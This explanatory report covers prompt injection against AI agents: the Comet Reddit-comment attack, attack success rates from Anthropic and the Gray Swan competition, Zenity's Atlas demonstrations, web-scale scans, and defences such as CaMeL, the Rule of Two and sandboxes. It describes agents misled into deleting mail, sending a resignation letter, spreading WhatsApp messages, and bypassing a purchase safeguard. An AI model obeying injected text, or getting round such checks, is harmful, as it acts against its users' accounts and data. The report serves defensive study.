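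The attacker only had to be able to post a comment, and the attack didn't depend on any fault in Reddit or Gmail. Brave reported the problem in Comet on 25 July, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. By 13 August the fault appeared to be gone, but after publishing its account Brave found that Comet still wasn't fully protected. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported related flaws in Comet and another browser, Fellou. Brave had a commercial interest in a rival's faults because it was developing its own browsing agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the original vulnerability.

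### How often do attacks succeed?

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports August 2025 tests of 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email posing as a security notice got the agent to delete the user's messages without asking. New safeguards cut the attacks' overall success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic ran these tests in the agent's autonomous mode, whereas in normal mode the agent asked users before taking risky actions.

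In November, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could combine known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. By 2026, no attack in the test Anthropic had built for the pilot worked against its newer models, so it switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic published the results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

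| Anthropic's test | Model | Success against the model alone | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Both rows for Opus 4.5 use the safeguards of November 2025. In that month's test, they stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about one in twenty in the test with newer attacks. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading between the two tests, but the drop is most likely because the safeguards worked mainly against the kinds of attack their designers already knew about.

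Public competitions test many companies' models under the same conditions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. For example, it had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the action, and a model judged the reply.

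Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance, so more capable models won't necessarily fix the problem unless developers also train them to resist these attacks. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

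These percentages could overstate or understate the risk. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also count every exploratory attempt, which lowers them. Participants submitted about 68,000 of their attempts for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

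### Many attempts, and attacks that adapt

An attacker usually needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, matters more than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. If each has an 8.5% chance, ten attempts have a 59% chance.

Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are much easier to hijack than others and people learn from their failures. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of participants running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attacks placed in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks addressed directly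 to the agent. With a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries.

Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" for security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. That may be too strong when failed attempts alert the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks. But they can often do this in private, so the failed attempts never appear in the victims' logs. The Hacker News (2026) describes a system that rewrote a scam page until an AI browser stopped objecting and entered a victim's login details. A page that works on one copy of an agent can work on everyone who uses the same agent.

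For the same reason, a good score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who know how it works. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defences whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find such attacks first, using a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The attacking model writes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on the response before making a final attempt. Unlike outside attackers, it can read the agent's private reasoning.

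In one attack it found, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

### Old scams with a new victim

A page can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, a 2026 paper, starts from tricks that criminals developed to fool people. Playtech's examples include fake banners, misleading buttons, pages that demand a new login and forms that ask for irrelevant information. An agent may treat such a request as something it has to get past, even when a person might notice that it doesn't belong to the task.

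The paper lists 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models. The researchers built 18 of them and tested 14 on four major models from several companies. The attacks worked across those models. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more harmful form. The researchers sort the agents' mistakes into five types.

These counts show how many kinds of attack are possible, but not how often a typical user would fall victim to one. Defences that search for injected instructions can also miss a convincing fake login page, because it may not contain any.

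### Will the problem ever go away?

OpenAI wrote on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. Two weeks earlier, David C had written for the NCSC that there was a good chance nobody would ever fix it as thoroughly as SQL injection has been fixed. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also says that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

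OpenAI and the NCSC reach similar conclusions for different reasons. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, as fraudsters do, and hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. David C argues that, because of how the models work, training and labels can make a model more likely to respect the difference between instructions and data but can't guarantee that it will. David C suggests that a language model may not be a good choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

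The NCSC's argument means that current models can't be guaranteed to resist these attacks, but it doesn't set a minimum success rate for them. People still bank online even though some fall for scams. That comparison is limited because a scam that fools one person won't necessarily fool the next, while millions of people may use the same agent. If a million agents each encountered one attack, even a 0.3% success rate would mean 3,000 compromised runs.

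### Improvement since 2025

Anthropic's 2026 results are the strongest published evidence of progress. On the harder test, the attack success rate without added safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic also tested models with two safeguards, one that scans what the agent reads and one that compares each planned action with the user's request. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low in severity.

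Anthropic designed and ran these tests on its own product, and it adds successful attacks to the library it uses for training, so later models should do better on similar attacks. Even if none of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The next set of attacks may also raise the measured rate again, as happened with Opus 4.5.

Outside researchers could still turn OpenAI's Atlas against its user in 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes demonstrations that the security company Zenity presented that August. In one, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and a page led it to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The message invited recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread. In another, Atlas's safeguards stopped it from completing an Amazon purchase, but the researchers found a way around them. They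 identified more than 20 problems in products from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas, so the demonstrations may not work on the current version.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

People already put instructions for AI systems on ordinary websites, but few of those known so far are dangerous. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

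The sites' operators placed about 81% of the injections in the archive, while comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. Many were attempts to disrupt, detect or turn away AI systems that collect web pages. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Other injections were meant to improve somebody's reputation. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page's code that a browser doesn't display.

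Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such text works, using 13 models in 5,200 trials. Models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and smaller models followed them most often. When models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to 0.2–1.1%. The models only had to summarise pages, so the trials don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

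Google scanned the same public archive in 2026 and found that many apparent injections were examples in articles about the subject. According to SecurityWeek, the real ones included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. A small number tried to get an AI system to send out private data, but Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published methods at scale.

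Some criminals have tried injection for profit. Playtech describes cases published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One page advertising "military glasses" contained hidden text meant to convince an automated reviewer that the ad was already approved. Another page contained 24 separate injection attempts. These pages targeted systems that screen ads, not personal agents with access to a user's accounts.

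The scans probably miss many attacks. A search for known phrases can't find an attack with new wording, and a public archive doesn't include private emails or shared documents. Google also left social media for a separate study, although a social media comment misled Comet. Victims may not report attacks either, because they have no reason to look for one if the agent hides what it did.

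## Which designs limit the damage a misled agent can do?

The most effective designs take options away from an agent before it reads anything a stranger could have written. An agent with no way to send data out can't leak an inbox, however persuasive an attacker's text is. But users often want the options these designs remove. On simulated banking tasks, a design called CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but its security policies cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from about two-thirds to 37.5%.

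### Fewer successful attacks, or less harmful ones

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions or filter those instructions out of its input. Both methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't change what the agent can do if one does succeed.

Filters often do worse against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents run simulated errands such as banking and travel while reading material that contains injections. The attacker rewrote the injections after seeing which ones worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Agents using PIGuard or a second filter also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

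Attacks succeeded most often when the user told the agent to follow instructions in outside text. If the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, an injection can pass as one more item on the list. A request to change an address to 1234 Maple Street, by contrast, fully specifies the action. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 54% of the time on requests of the first kind and 17% on the second. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11% for both.

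How often an agent is misled also depends on the model. Even with no added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 0.3% of the standard attacks. Training models to resist attacks is therefore worthwhile, and it usually inconveniences users less than restricting what the agent can do.

### Three ingredients of a theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

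Suppose someone tells an agent, "Book me a hotel for the conference. The dates are in the organiser's email." The agent can read the inbox, browse hotel sites, send email and pay with a saved card. It therefore has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write, such as emails and hotel descriptions, and can send data out. It can do this by email, through the comments box of a booking form, or just by loading a web page, because the address it requests can contain the data. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the data theft. Willison warns that users can easily create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, none of whom controls the result.

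A misled agent can also do harm without exposing any secrets. For example, an instruction in a hotel description could lead it to book the most expensive suite at the user's expense. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third ingredient. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or its actions should be checked in some other reliable way.

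For the travel agent, the rule leaves three choices.

| What the agent gives up | How it would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only email from known senders and hotel listings from a trusted source | Messages from new senders, and most hotel websites |
| Private data and accounts | It searches in a fresh browser with no logins | The user has to type in the dates and pay |
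| Freedom to act | It reads everything and prepares a booking, which the user confirms | The user has to check every booking |

Meta chooses the last option in its travel assistant example, and also stops the assistant from visiting web addresses it has made up. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. It could search the open web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening private files.

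The rule reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A known sender's account may have been hacked, and a user may confirm a booking without reading it. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### Choosing the steps before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six designs for more limited agents, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

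The strictest design is the action selector. The model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as "show my next booking" or "cancel my booking", and never sees the results, so an injection in a hotel page can't affect it. But the developer has to foresee every action, and the model can't do tasks that depend on the results, such as comparing hotels.

With plan-then-execute, the model writes its full list of actions before it reads any outside text. For the conference trip, it might plan to read the organiser's email, search for hotels on those dates, book the cheapest one near the venue and email the user a confirmation. An injection can't add a step that forwards the inbox, but it can still change what goes into the existing steps, such as the dates or the wording of the confirmation.

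Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model returns either something too simple to contain an instruction, such as a number, or a named placeholder that the privileged model can pass along without seeing the text it stands for. For the hotel search, a separate quarantined call could read each description and return a rating from 1 to 5. A dishonest hotel could inflate its own rating, but it couldn't lower a competitor's or start a payment.

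Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning first, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does next. A database assistant loses more, since it can't look at one result and decide to run another query. The team based these judgements on case studies and didn't measure the losses.

Several of these designs are workflows adopted for security. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends plan-then-execute for both its predictability and its resistance to injection. The shop's refund workflow was built for reliability, but it already has much of this protection. A customer who hides instructions in a complaint might get it misfiled, but can't choose the refund amount. The main difference is that a developer wrote the refund workflow once, while in plan-then-execute a planning model writes a new workflow for every request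 and ordinary code makes the agent follow it.

### How CaMeL sends Bob his document

Separating the two models still leaves the agent open to some attacks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with an example from the paper in which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL that spring. A user asks, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent would then follow its original plan but send the document to the attacker.

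CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program line by line, finds the notes. It tags them with their source and with who may read them.
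3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and an email address in a required format. Both inherit the tags on the notes, so the interpreter knows that they came from an untrusted source.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

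The attacker's address fails the check at step 5, but the policy can't check whether the document is the one Bob asked for. If the notes name the wrong document, the agent may still send it, as long as Bob is allowed to read it.

### What CaMeL costs

In an early result reported in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. They also tested it under attack, but some of those runs did not finish.

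| CaMeL on banking tasks | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Choosing the steps in advance provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the task's plan would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also blocked almost half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise do. Ma and colleagues likewise found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but on four of five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

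CaMeL can't complete tasks in which an untrusted file has to supply the details, such as paying a bill when only the file gives the amount and the payee. The policy can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one, so it blocks both. A product could ask the user instead, which would allow some of these tasks to be completed but would interrupt the user more often.

One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. For this task, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker exploited this successfully when the policies were off, so planning first doesn't help if the plan makes the choice of tool depend on the file.

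Garby and colleagues built their own agent to recover the lost tasks. Its plan can authorize the agent in advance to act on a particular untrusted value. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Tracking the source of the data can't prevent this, because the user had chosen to rely on that source.

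CaMeL has other gaps. Its tracking can miss what a program reveals by *not* doing something. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret. Tallam and Miller add that response times, error messages and the number of requests can also leak data. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, so it doesn't protect someone who pastes in an attacker's text.

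Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and the extra model calls take time. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters.

### Successors in 2026

Agents that each use CaMeL can still be insecure when they work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the job both treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it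 planned and sent the extra email.

The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds checks on the plan before it runs.

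*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about when such designs work. If, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently removed every tool an injection could use, the injection can't leak anything that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't see the timing of the agent's messages. Removing the tools later, even just before the agent reads a secret, isn't enough, because the agent may already have other private data in its memory.

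A travel agent under this rule would lose its booking tool when it opened the first email. Dongol points out that software would also count as secure if it refused every tool call, so developers have to test usefulness separately. All of this evidence comes from benchmarks and proofs, not from products with real users.

### Why browsing doesn't fit

Dongol's proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses every action, because these agents don't make a plan before reading untrusted text. Most browser agents work this way because web pages are hard to predict. An agent booking a hotel may find that it is full, that the site offers two rates with different cancellation terms, or that a cookie notice covers the button. A planner that isn't allowed to see the page has to prepare for all of these in advance.

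Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, and a quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran.

They tested the design on 109 computer tasks from OSWorld that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. It solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The second figure is of little use for tasks that an agent can't safely repeat, such as booking a hotel. Still, the result is better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen. They also found that success depended mostly on the planner, so stronger models should help.

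The design prevents a web page from adding new actions, but the page can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. The program may then take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation and end up on an attacker's site, for example. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking what the model reported, and attacks got past both. CaMeL's policies are also hard to apply to clicks, because a rule can allow email to trusted addresses, but a click at a given screen position could do almost anything.

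### Limits for agents that choose their own steps

An agent that has to react to each page needs limits that don't depend on a plan. The table shows six such limits applied to the travel agent.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Bookings the user hasn't confirmed | The user approves without looking | Interruptions, and no unattended work |
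| Narrow credentials | Use of accounts and folders outside the task | Misuse of the access that remains | Setting up access for each task |
| Spending limit | Large losses | A bad booking below the limit | Refusal of good bookings above it |
| Payment mandate | Payments outside terms the user has signed | A bad hotel that fits the terms | Stating the terms in advance |
| Site restrictions | Visits to unknown sites | Malicious text on a permitted site | Fewer hotels to choose from |
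| Sandbox without logins | Access to the user's accounts and files | Misleading search results | Logging in and paying by hand |

Human approval works best when it covers one exact action. Suppose a user who wants to send a reply approves the email tool. Dongol shows that an injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data, and the software then refuses to send the real reply. If the user instead approves the exact message, the software blocks any other text.

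The 2026 surveys of developers suggest that people also get tired of approving actions, though they didn't measure how often users approve a hijacked one. Experts can be inattentive too. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an attentive user can miss data that an attacker has hidden in an email as invisible characters. Checking a message is harder still when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

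Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user for approval less often. The agent would read freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and need strict approval for payments and outgoing email. Deciding which actions are safe is hard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even an email to a colleague can be risky, because a prompt injection could make it ask the colleague to approve something dangerous.

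Software outside the model also has to enforce the approval, or the agent may skip it, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's security testers attacked various agents over six months. The testers routinely got past written instructions to avoid dangerous behaviour, and past second models that judged whether an action was safe. Often they only had to say that they were debugging the system.

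Narrow credentials are more dependable, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. NVIDIA's testers also found passwords and access keys where agents could read them, and got some agents to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA recommends keeping these secrets away from the agent entirely, or giving it a key that covers one task and expires soon afterwards.

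Blocking outgoing connections by default, with a short list of exceptions, made the testers' attacks slower and less reliable. This restriction interferes little with an agent that works with a few known services, but much more with one meant to search the web. Attacks can also come from permitted sites. The Comet attack started on Reddit and went through Gmail, and many users would have allowed both.

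Spending limits and payment mandates restrict what a misled agent can buy, but neither protects the inbox. A spending limit needs no judgement from the model or the user, but it has to apply to total spending. With a limit of £300 per booking, a misled agent could make five bookings and spend £1,500. A payment mandate is a more specific safeguard, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised, such as one hotel room in Lisbon from 3 to 5 March for at most £300. The payment service checks each payment against it. If the mandate names the hotel and the price, it works like approval of an exact action, but the user has to choose the hotel first. If it specifies only "a hotel in Lisbon", the agent can choose the hotel, but so can anyone who misleads the agent.

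A sandbox protects the user's inbox as long as the user doesn't connect the inbox to it. For example, the agent can search for hotels in a browser with no saved logins, and the user can then log in and pay. A deceptive hotel page could still mislead the agent into ranking that hotel first, but the page would have no access to the user's email or card.
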